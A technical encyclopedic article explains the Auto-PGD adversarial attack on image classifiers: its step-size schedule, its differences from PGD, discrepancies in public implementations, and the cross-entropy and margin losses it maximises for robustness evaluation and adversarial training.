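# Auto-PGD (APGD): an adaptive projected gradient attack and its use in adversarial training

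## Adversarial perturbations, projected gradient attacks and adversarial training

Auto-PGD (APGD) is an algorithm that searches for small changes to an input that make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a variant of projected gradient descent (PGD), then the most popular attack of this type. PGD repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the classifier's loss, using a step size that the user has to set in advance, whereas APGD adjusts the step size during the search. Researchers use APGD mainly to measure how well classifiers withstand attack, and some also use it to generate altered inputs for training more robust classifiers.

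### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier takes an image x as a list of d numbers and returns K scores g₁(x), …, g_K(x), called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and K = 10. Each colour value lies between 0 and 1 and usually comes from a file with 256 levels, spaced 1/255 apart.

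If a classifier assigns an image x to its correct class c, an adversarial example is a second image z, close to x, whose highest logit belongs to a class other than c. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that classifiers misclassify such images far more often than images with random noise, even noise of much larger magnitude. An attacker has to search for adversarial examples, and how easy they are to find depends on what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as one with full access to the network's architecture, its weights and any defence built around it, but not to random numbers that the defence draws at test time. This attacker can compute the gradient of any differentiable function of the logits with respect to the pixels. A black-box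 attacker lacks that access and works from the classifier's outputs or from a substitute network.

The threat model defines "close" by fixing which changes the attacker may make, usually those that stay within a ball of radius ε (epsilon) around x in one of three norms. The radii below are the usual ones for CIFAR-10, as given in *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021); the conversions into levels are simple arithmetic.

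| Norm | Quantity it limits | Radius ε | A concentrated change at the limit | The same limit spread over all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one value | 8/255 | One value by 8 levels | 8 levels each |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.5 | One value by half its range | About 2.3 levels each |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 12 | Twelve values across their full range | About 1 level each |

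None of these balls contains another. Shifting every value by 8 levels stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. Moving a single value by half its range stays inside the ℓ2 ball but is sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and radius.

The altered image must also keep every value in [0,1], so the attacker is limited to the intersection of the ball with the box [0,1]ᵈ. For example, a value of 0.98 cannot rise by 8/255 because it would exceed 1. *Mind the Box* shows that this constraint matters most for ℓ1, where the radius is much larger.

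### The attack as constrained maximisation

Whether the classifier is wrong is a yes-or-no matter, and a function that jumps between two values has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore maximise a differentiable stand-in, the surrogate loss L:

maximise L(g(z), c) subject to ‖z − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and z ∈ [0,1]ᵈ

L is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The attacker tries to increase this loss, which training normally decreases.

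To see which way to move, let w be the gradient of L at the current point. For a small change δ the loss rises by roughly Σ wᵢδᵢ. The best move of size η is then the δ that makes this sum largest while ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ η, and optimisation textbooks call it the steepest ascent step. Under ℓ∞ each entry may change by up to η whatever the others do, so every term wᵢδᵢ can be maximised separately, by giving δᵢ the size η and the sign of wᵢ:

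δ = η · sign(w)

Under ℓ2 the entries share one allowance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ η‖w‖₂, and equality holds when δ points along the gradient:

δ = η · w / ‖w‖₂

(Under ℓ1, the whole allowance goes to the entry with the largest gradient, so progress is very slow.) Both formulas discard the gradient's length because, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) observe in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, gradients at the original examples are typically too small for plain gradient steps to make efficient progress. But if the gradient at a pixel is exactly zero, the sign function, as defined in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022), returns 0 and the pixel doesn't change.

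A step can carry the point out of the permitted set, and projection P brings it back to the nearest permitted point in Euclidean distance. For ℓ∞ this amounts to clipping each entry of the overshooting point u. Because the ball and the image box are both boxes, one formula takes care of both:

P(u)ᵢ = min( max(uᵢ, xᵢ − ε, 0), xᵢ + ε, 1 )

For ℓ2 the nearest point of the ball lies on the straight line back to x:

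P(u) = x + (u − x) · min(1, ε / ‖u − x‖₂)

The attack then clips each entry to [0,1]. This can only move entries closer to x, so the result stays inside the ball, although it may not be the nearest point in the intersection of the ball and the [0,1] box.

### From one step to projected gradient descent

The simplest attack takes a single ℓ∞ step of full length. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

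z = x + ε · sign(∇L(g(x), c))

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for FGSM starts from a linear model. If the model has n weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε, so many changes too small to notice add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. FGSM needs only one gradient computation per image, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images it produced with ε = 0.25.

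FGSM is exact for logistic regression. For a deep network, it relies on a linear approximation across the whole ball, which gets less accurate with distance from the original input. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single long step with many short ones, changing each pixel by one intensity level at a time, then recomputing the gradient and clipping after every step. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this basic iterative method reduced the accuracy of the Inception v3 network more than FGSM did for ε below 48 levels.

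PGD in its standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They start the search at a random point of the ball, x⁽⁰⁾, and then repeat for N steps (the iteration budget):

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(g(x⁽ᵏ⁾), c)) )

For an ℓ2 ball, the normalised gradient replaces the sign of the gradient. An attack that starts at x and takes N steps of length ε/N cannot leave the ball, but PGD needs the projection because, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes, its start is random and its step size is unrestricted.

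This example works through one step on three grey pixels, with invented pixel values and gradients. It uses ε = 8 and η = 2, both in levels out of 255, as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 120 | 4 | 200 |
| Current point x⁽ᵏ⁾ | 127 | 1 | 195 |
| Gradient | 0.003 | −0.5 | 0.00002 |
| After the step | 129 | −1 | 197 |
| Permitted range | 112 to 128 | 0 to 12 | 192 to 208 |
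| After projection, x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ | 128 | 0 | 197 |

The edge of the ball stops the first pixel and the edge of the image box stops the second. The third moves the full two levels, although its gradient is 25,000 times smaller than its neighbour's. An ℓ2 step of length 2 from the same point would have put almost all of its length into the second pixel.

PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The peaks lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another, but their loss values were nearly the same. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find significantly better peaks than PGD, though they granted that isolated peaks with much higher loss might exist.

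Momentum is one way to climb past a poor peak. In Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the attack keeps a running sum m of past gradients, each divided by its ℓ1 norm because gradient magnitudes vary between iterations, and steps along the sign of the sum:

m⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = μ · m⁽ᵏ⁾ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,  x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(m⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)

Setting the decay factor μ to 0 reduces the method to the plain iterated attack. Momentum helped mostly when Dong and colleagues tested their images on networks other than the one they had attacked. Images made against Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 48.8% of cases with momentum and 22.8% without. Both versions fooled Inception v3 itself every time, so that test does not show whether momentum helps a white-box attack on a robust model.

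Croce and Hein use another form, which carries over part of the previous movement in place of past gradients. Writing s for the steepest ascent direction of the chosen norm:

z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · s(∇L) )

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · (z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + (1 − α) · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

With α = 0.75, each move is three quarters of the new PGD step plus one quarter of the previous displacement. The sum may land outside the permitted set, so a second projection brings it back. With a constant η, this is PGD with momentum. APGD uses the same update but changes η during the attack.

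### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The obvious defence is to train on the attacker's images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, recomputed the latter against the current weights throughout training, and brought the error rate on FGSM examples down from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) connected the practice with robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that plans for the worst case within a set of uncertain inputs. Mądry and colleagues then made the following objective, with θ for the network's weights and S for the set of permitted perturbations, the centre of their method:

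minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,c₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(g_θ(x + δ), c) ]

E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. The formula is attractive because a small enough inner maximum for an image means that no permitted attack on that image can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

That guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which nobody can compute for networks of useful size. The loss is not a concave function of the pixels. It has many separate peaks, and a gradient gives no information about peaks elsewhere. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes finding the optimum as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. PGD finds a permitted point where the loss is a lower bound on the maximum.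 Training lowers this bound, but that does not guarantee a lower maximum. Danskin's theorem, the usual mathematical justification, allows a trainer to take the gradient at the worst perturbation as if that perturbation were fixed. Maini and colleagues note that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack stops short of the maximum, though adversarial training still seems to work well in practice.

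Adversarial training can fail when the attack used stops far short of the maximum loss. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with a large ε, they overfitted to the narrow range of images that FGSM produces, and the trained networks had no robustness to PGD.

### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly both before and after an attack. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail because its search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and for a given model, a lower measured value means a stronger attack.

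A CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty, with the same weights and the same perturbation limit of 8 pixel levels throughout. FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten points. Even PGD with many steps can overstate robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a variant of adversarial training, and measured 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks.

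They attribute such gaps to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. The loss landscape may be flat, jagged or random around the image, so an attack that follows the gradient moves erratically or not at all, and its failure looks like robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks adapted to each defence broke six completely and one partially. PGD-based adversarial training, one of the other two, did not rely on masking.

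Their paper also lists symptoms evaluators can check for. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats an iterated one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. It is also suspicious if a larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate, or if an attack with no limit on ε fails on some images, since an unlimited attacker can replace the whole image. Passing these checks does not prove a model robust, and Athalye and colleagues say the symptoms may not cover every case.

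PGD can also be a weak attack when the defender has not deliberately masked gradients. Croce and Hein attribute many overestimates of robustness to two common choices in running PGD, the fixed step size η and the cross-entropy loss.

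## How APGD chooses its steps

Croce and Hein find three faults in PGD, all connected with its fixed step size. First, a fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. Second, the steps don't depend on the iteration budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations begins exactly as a run of 10 does. In their tests the loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not lead to better results. They therefore consider the number of iterations a misleading guide to an attack's strength. Third, PGD keeps the same step size whether the loss is rising or not.

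A one-variable example shows the problem with a fixed step size. Suppose PGD maximizes f(x) = −(x − 0.3)², which peaks at 0.3, over the interval from −1 to 1, a one-dimensional ball of radius ε = 1 around 0. It starts at 0 with a fixed step of 2 and no momentum. The slope at 0 is positive, so the step leads to 2 and the projection brings it back to 1. At 1 the slope is negative, so the next step ends at −1. From then on PGD alternates between 1 and −1, both of which are worse than the starting point. A step of 0.25 would have worked well, reaching 0.25 in one iteration. A step of 0.01 would have covered only a third of the distance to the peak in ten iterations. On a real network, the attacker doesn't know in advance which step size will work well.

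### The algorithm line by line

Write f(z) for L(g(z), c), the surrogate loss at the image z. APGD needs f, the permitted set, a starting point x⁽⁰⁾, a budget of N iterations and a list of checkpoints, which follow from N. It then runs as follows:

1. Set η = 2ε and take one ordinary PGD step from x⁽⁰⁾ to x⁽¹⁾. Store whichever of the two points has the higher loss as x_max, and its loss as f_max.
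2. For k = 1, …, N − 1, compute x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ with the momentum update given earlier, using α = 0.75.
3. If f(x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾) is greater than f_max, store the new point and its loss.
4. If k is a checkpoint and at least one of two conditions holds, halve η and replace x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ with x_max.
5. After the last iteration, return x_max and f_max.

In the pseudocode, each step is η times the gradient, but in practice Croce and Hein use the steepest ascent directions given earlier for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which trains networks on APGD examples, does the same.

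The initial step size, 2ε, is the full width of the ball. Under ℓ∞, a step of this size moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to or past the edge of its permitted range, whatever its starting value, and the projection then puts it exactly on the edge. If every gradient entry is non-zero, the intermediate point z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ is therefore a corner of the permitted box, determined only by the signs of the gradient. Under ℓ2, a step of length 2ε from a point at most ε from the centre ends at least ε from the centre, so z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ lands on the surface of the ball after projection, unless the limits on pixel values move it inwards.

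The momentum update keeps APGD from going all the way to z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Croce and Hein use it because the early steps are so large that they want to keep some bias from the preceding ones. The effect is easy to calculate for a pixel whose gradient changes sign at every iteration. PGD with a step of 2ε throws such a pixel from +ε to −ε and back. Under APGD's update the pixel settles into a swing between +a and −a, where

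−a = a + 0.75 · (−ε − a) + 0.25 · 2a

This gives a = 3ε/7, or about 0.43ε. The update more than halves the swing, but only a shorter step can end it.

Because APGD stores x_max, later iterations cannot make the result worse. APGD also restarts from x_max whenever it reduces the step size. A smaller step makes the search more local, and Croce and Hein argue that a local search should take place near the best point found so far. This differs from the random restarts that evaluators often use with PGD, which rerun the whole attack from a new random point. APGD can use random restarts as well.

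Returning to x_max doesn't clear the momentum. The next iteration uses the jump from the last ordinary iterate to x_max as the previous displacement and adds a quarter of it to the new move, even though no gradient step produced that jump.

### Two conditions for halving the step

Let w₀ = 0, w₁, w₂, … be the checkpoints. At checkpoint wⱼ, APGD looks back over the iterations since wⱼ₋₁. Condition 1 counts how many of them raised the loss:

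Σ 1[ f(x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾) > f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ] < ρ · (wⱼ − wⱼ₋₁), summed over i = wⱼ₋₁, …, wⱼ − 1

The bracket is 1 if the loss rose and 0 if it did not, and ρ = 0.75, so APGD halves the step when fewer than three quarters of the iterations raised the loss. This detects overshooting like that in the example, where the point jumps back and forth across a peak and about half of the moves lower the loss.

Condition 2 concerns the best loss. With η(k) for the step size at iteration k and f_max(k) for the highest loss in the first k iterations, it reads:

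η(wⱼ₋₁) = η(wⱼ) and f_max(wⱼ₋₁) = f_max(wⱼ)

The first equation holds if APGD did not change the step size at the previous checkpoint, and the second holds if the search has found no higher loss since then. Croce and Hein added this condition to keep the search from getting stuck in cycles. Suppose the loss repeatedly climbs through the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and falls back to 1. Four out of five moves increase the loss, so Condition 1 does not trigger a smaller step. Since the best loss stays at 5, Condition 2 reduces the step size and ends the cycle.

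Condition 2 cannot apply at two checkpoints in a row, because it requires that the step size did not change at the previous one. After a halving, the search restarts from its best point and has at least one full period to improve on it before Condition 2 can halve the step size again for lack of improvement. Condition 1 has no such delay and can halve the step size at every checkpoint.

Both conditions check only which loss values are larger, and the step directions ignore the gradient's length, so only the ranking of points by loss matters. For example, if the attacker replaces the logarithm of the correct class's probability with the probability itself, APGD visits the same points in exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding can make the two losses lead to different points.

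Croce and Hein say the rule is meant to keep the step size while the objective grows fast enough, but Condition 1 measures how often the objective grows, not by how much. A search that gains a millionth at every iteration passes both tests and keeps its step size.

### The checkpoints and the shift from exploration to local search

The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the budget, rounded up to whole iterations: wⱼ = ⌈pⱼN⌉, with p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

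pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

Each period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, but never shorter than 6%. The first period takes 22% of the iterations and the next ones take 19%, 16%, 13%, 10% and 7%. The following period would take 4%, so the minimum of 6% applies from there on. Adding up gives 0.22, 0.41, 0.57, 0.70, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99, and a ninth checkpoint would fall at 1.05, beyond the end of the run. For N = 100, the threshold of 75% and the halving rule give these figures:

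| Checkpoint | Iterations since the previous one | Rises needed to satisfy Condition 1's threshold | Step size afterwards if APGD halves it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

The step can thus fall from 2ε to ε/128. With the usual ε of 8/255, that is from 16 intensity levels to a sixteenth of a level. (Read literally, the pseudocode ends just after the halving at iteration 99 and never uses the last value.)

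Croce and Hein think of the run as exploration followed by exploitation. Large steps move the search quickly through the whole ball to find a promising region, and small steps then increase the loss within that region. They want a long exploration phase, and cite the success of random restarts with PGD as evidence that searching the whole input space helps. Later checkpoints can be closer together because smaller steps increase the loss more often, though by less each time.

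In the first 22 iterations, the steps add up to 44ε, enough to cross the ball 22 times. If APGD halves the step at every checkpoint, the steps in the last 30 iterations, after iteration 70, add up to 1.98ε, just under the width of the ball. Leaving aside momentum and returns to the best point, no pixel can then cross from one edge of its range to the other, so these iterations refine the result of the first 70.

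APGD can shrink its step only at scheduled checkpoints, and whether it does depends on the progress of the search. If the loss keeps rising and the search keeps finding better points, the step stays at 2ε however many checkpoints pass.

Since the checkpoints scale with N, a larger budget lengthens the exploration. In Croce and Hein's runs, the loss rose more slowly at first with larger budgets but ended higher. Stopping a 1,000-iteration attack after 100 iterations is therefore not equivalent to running a 100-iteration attack. The longer run reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 220, so its step is still 2ε at iteration 100, when the shorter run has finished its local search.

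### The one-dimensional example with APGD

We can now run APGD on the function where PGD failed, again starting at 0 with an initial step of 2ε = 2. With a budget of N = 10 iterations, the first checkpoint is at iteration ⌈2.2⌉ = 3.

The first step has no momentum and ends at 1, as before. There the slope is negative, so the PGD part of the next step leads to −1, and the full update gives

x⁽²⁾ = 1 + 0.75 · (−1 − 1) + 0.25 · (1 − 0) = −0.25

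At −0.25 the slope is positive and the PGD part leads to 1:

x⁽³⁾ = −0.25 + 0.75 · (1 + 0.25) + 0.25 · (−0.25 − 1) = 0.375

| Iterate | Position | f | Did f rise? | Best point so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0900 | | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.4900 | No | 0 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.3025 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −0.0056 | Yes | 0.375 |

At the checkpoint, two of the three steps have raised f. Condition 1 requires at least 0.75 · 3 = 2.25, so APGD halves the step size to 1 and returns to the best point, 0.375, which here is also the latest iterate. The pseudocode computes one more step, to −0.5, before it applies the test, and then discards that step.

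In the rest of the run, APGD halves the step again at checkpoints 5 and 7. Its ninth iterate, 0.234, is its best and lies 0.066 from the peak. Without any halving, the same momentum update would have passed through 0.375 and then settled into the ±3/7 oscillation calculated above. PGD with a fixed step of 0.25 gets slightly closer, within 0.05 of the peak, but the attacker would have had to choose that step in advance, whereas APGD reached it automatically from a starting step eight times as long.

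### Where public code departs from the pseudocode

Most people run APGD from existing code, which differs slightly from the published algorithm. Two PyTorch versions, the *apgd eval* file on Hugging Face and the one in the attack library Torchattacks, make the same changes.

The change with the largest effect concerns rounding. Croce and Hein compute each checkpoint as a fraction of N and round it up. The two programs instead convert the fractions 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 into whole numbers of iterations at the outset, rounding down but never below 1, and build the periods from those. For N = 100 the results agree, but for smaller budgets they can differ a good deal:

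| N | Checkpoints from the formula | Checkpoints in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, then every iteration |
| 25 | 6, 11, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24, 25 | 5, 9, 12, 14, then every iteration |
| 50 | 11, 21, 29, 35, 40, 44, 47, 50 | 11, 21, 30, 38, 45 |
| 100 | 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93, 99 | The same |

With 25 iterations, the code can halve the step fourteen times before the last move, down to ε/8192. With 50, it can do so only five times, down to ε/16. Doubling the budget can therefore leave the final step much coarser, the opposite of what one would expect from a budget-aware method. Torchattacks uses 10 iterations by default, a setting where the schedules disagree. In the one-dimensional example, the code's schedule would apply the test after two steps, when only one of them has raised f and the best point is still 0. It would return to 0 with a step of 1 and never visit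 0.375. Adversarial training commonly uses budgets of ten steps or fewer, and the discussion of training loops covers what such short schedules mean for it.

Both programs attack a batch of images at once and keep a separate step size for each image. They use the same checkpoints for the whole batch but check the two conditions separately for each image. This matches the pseudocode, which describes the search for a single image, and it prevents an easy image from affecting the step size for a difficult one.

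Several smaller differences affect how the programs count successes:

- The code halves the step when exactly 75% of the moves raised the loss, whereas the published condition requires fewer than 75%. With N = 100 this can matter only in the third period, because 16 is the only period length divisible by four.
- The code does not compare the first step with the loss at the starting point. It compares it with an empty entry in its table of losses, which has the value zero. The cross-entropy loss is positive in practice, so the first step counts as a success even if it lowered the loss.
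- After a return to the best point, the code judges the next step against the loss just before the return. A step that goes down from the best point can therefore still count as a rise.
- Condition 2 cannot apply at the first checkpoint, because the code begins as if it had just halved the step.

These details probably change little with a budget of 100 iterations, since they affect only one or two counts in a period of 22 or 19 iterations, but when a period is a single iteration, one count decides whether the step shrinks.

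Unlike the pseudocode, the code applies the test before it computes the next step, so it has no step to discard. It also stores the gradient at the best point along with the point itself. In the pseudocode, APGD overwrites the new iterate in up to eight of 100 iterations, although an overwritten iterate can still become x_max if its loss is high enough.

The code also specifies the starting point more precisely. For ℓ∞, it draws a random number for each pixel and rescales them all so that the largest change is exactly ε. For ℓ2, it draws a random direction and moves a distance ε along it. In both cases, the starting point is on the surface of the ball before the program clips the pixel values to [0,1].

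Unlike the pseudocode, *apgd eval* also keeps the latest misclassified point separately from the point with the highest loss, because the classifier may still get the highest-loss point right. For an evaluation, the program returns the misclassified point if it has found one, and it runs random restarts only on images that the classifier still gets right. Users who want the highest-loss point instead, for example for training, have to request it.

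### The constants behind "parameter-free"

Croce and Hein call APGD parameter-free because the user chooses only the budget N. The algorithm still contains seven constants: the initial step of 2ε, the factor of one half, the momentum weight of 0.75, the success threshold of 0.75, and the values 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 in the schedule. They acknowledge that the scheme's parameters could be adjusted, but they chose to fix them. The user must also choose a surrogate loss and the number of random restarts.

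Croce and Hein give sensible but qualitative reasons for a long exploration phase followed by shorter periods. These reasons would support a first period of 30% of the iterations as well as one of 22%. Their use of the same values for every dataset and model they tested, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, better supports the choice of constants. Even if the values are not optimal, fixing them leaves an evaluator fewer settings to get wrong and makes evaluations with the same budget and loss easier to compare. However, the values do not suit every model. On some defences that appear to mask gradients, PGD with a constant step of 2ε did better than APGD.

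Later work has not always kept APGD's original constants. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) uses ℓ∞ APGD to alter a single image in a conversation with an AI model. It keeps the momentum weight of 0.75 but starts with a step of 0.1ε, one-twentieth of the original, and runs for 2,000 or 3,000 iterations. The attack may still explore as far with this smaller step. If the schedule keeps its usual fractions, the first period of the 2,000-iteration run has 440 steps, which add up to 44ε, the same as in a standard 100-iteration run. The 2,000-iteration version also does not return the point with the best loss. To reproduce an attack that a paper calls "Auto-PGD", a reader therefore needs to know the initial step and the rule for choosing the output, as well as the number of iterations N.

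Torchattacks and *apgd eval* let the user set the success threshold ρ through an argument. A higher ρ makes APGD shorten its step sooner and so explore for less time. The momentum weight and the schedule's fractions are hard-coded, so changing them requires editing the code.

### An unrelated method with the same abbreviation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, use APGD to mean "alternating one-step projected gradient descent". Their method looks for one perturbation that works against several targets at once, such as several classifiers or images, and gives each target a weight. Each iteration takes one projected gradient step on the perturbation with the weights held constant, then one on the weights with the perturbation held constant. The second step shifts weight towards the targets that are hardest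 to attack.

This method uses step sizes set in advance and has no checkpoints, halving or return to a best point. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the losses are smooth and the step sizes small enough, it converges to a stationary point, where following the gradient gives no further improvement within the constraints. Their proof doesn't apply to Auto-PGD, and neither do the average improvements over PGD that they report on CIFAR-10 (17.48%, 35.21% and 9.39%), which come from attacks on several targets. Auto-PGD appeared in 2020, so "APGD" in an earlier paper must refer to something else.

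## The loss that APGD maximises

APGD sets the size of each step, but the surrogate loss determines its direction and which of the visited points counts as the best. A poorly chosen loss can make the attack fail in two ways, and cross-entropy, the usual choice, is prone to both. If the gradient of the loss is zero, no step size will move the image. If the loss is highest at an image that the classifier still gets right, even a search that finds this maximum will fail.

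### Cross-entropy and confident classifiers

With pᵢ for the probability that softmax assigns to class i, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels are

CE = −log p_c = −g_c + log Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

∇CE = −(1 − p_c) · ∇g_c + Σ pᵢ · ∇gᵢ, summed over i ≠ c

The first term lowers the correct logit, and the others raise each wrong logit in proportion to its current probability. As the classifier becomes more confident, p_c approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0 and every term shrinks. In exact arithmetic, this shrinking would not hurt an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero.

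Take four classes with logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the first class being correct, and multiply all the logits by 10 or 100. The classifier's decisions stay the same for every image, and so do its adversarial examples. In 32-bit arithmetic the weights in the gradient change as follows:

| Logits | Stored p₁ | Weight on ∇g₁ | Weight on ∇g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0.862 | −0.138 | 0.117 |
| (50, 30, 10, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
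| (500, 300, 100, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the true weight on ∇g₂ is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive 32-bit number (roughly 10⁻⁴⁵), so it rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero and no pixel moves. Since no step raises the loss, APGD halves its step size at every checkpoint, but the pixels still don't move. A gap of about 104 between the top logit and the rest is enough to cause this. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some researchers have proposed for adversarial training, a gap of about 17 would be enough.

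Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They ran 100 iterations of ℓ∞ PGD on 1,000 test images, using the cross-entropy loss with ε = 0.031 and dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate. In a separate test, they attacked the same network, with its original logits, using APGD and six fixed-step versions of PGD, all on cross-entropy. All seven attacks left 78.94% robust accuracy, so the choice of step size made no difference on this network.

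Changing the loss did affect the results. The next table compares APGD on cross-entropy with APGD on the targeted DLR loss, which is defined below. It covers four of the defences that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Clean accuracy | After APGD, cross-entropy | After APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
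| Atzmon and colleagues (2019) | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), second network | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 90.25% | 71.40% | 37.54% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% |

The targeted attack ran nine times per image and the cross-entropy attack ran once, but extra runs can't explain a fall from 89% to zero. Even Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy on Pang and colleagues' network to 35.82%, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Croce and Hein ran the rescaling test only on Atzmon and colleagues' network, so vanishing gradients may not be the cause in every row. On the last network, which is typical of ordinary adversarial training, cross-entropy did almost as well as the alternative.

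The second fault would remain even with unlimited numerical precision. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the prediction depends on whether any single wrong class exceeds it. Suppose one permitted image has logits (2, 1.9, 1.9) and another has (2, 2.1, −3), with the first class correct. The cross-entropy is higher at the first image (1.03 against 0.75), but only the second is misclassified. With K classes, a loss below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above log K guarantees a wrong one. For ten classes these bounds are 0.69 and 2.30, and a loss between them can occur with a correct or a wrong prediction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a three-class linear classifier for which the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy leaves the prediction correct, although another perturbation of the same length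 changes it.

### The margin loss and the DLR loss

Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, often called the CW loss, compares the correct logit with its strongest rival:

CW = −g_c + max gᵢ, over i ≠ c

The loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so if an adversarial example exists, any input that maximises the loss globally is adversarial. The gradient of the loss is ∇gⱼ − ∇g_c, where c is the correct class and j is the strongest wrong class. The weights on ∇gⱼ and ∇g_c are 1 and −1 however confident the classifier is.

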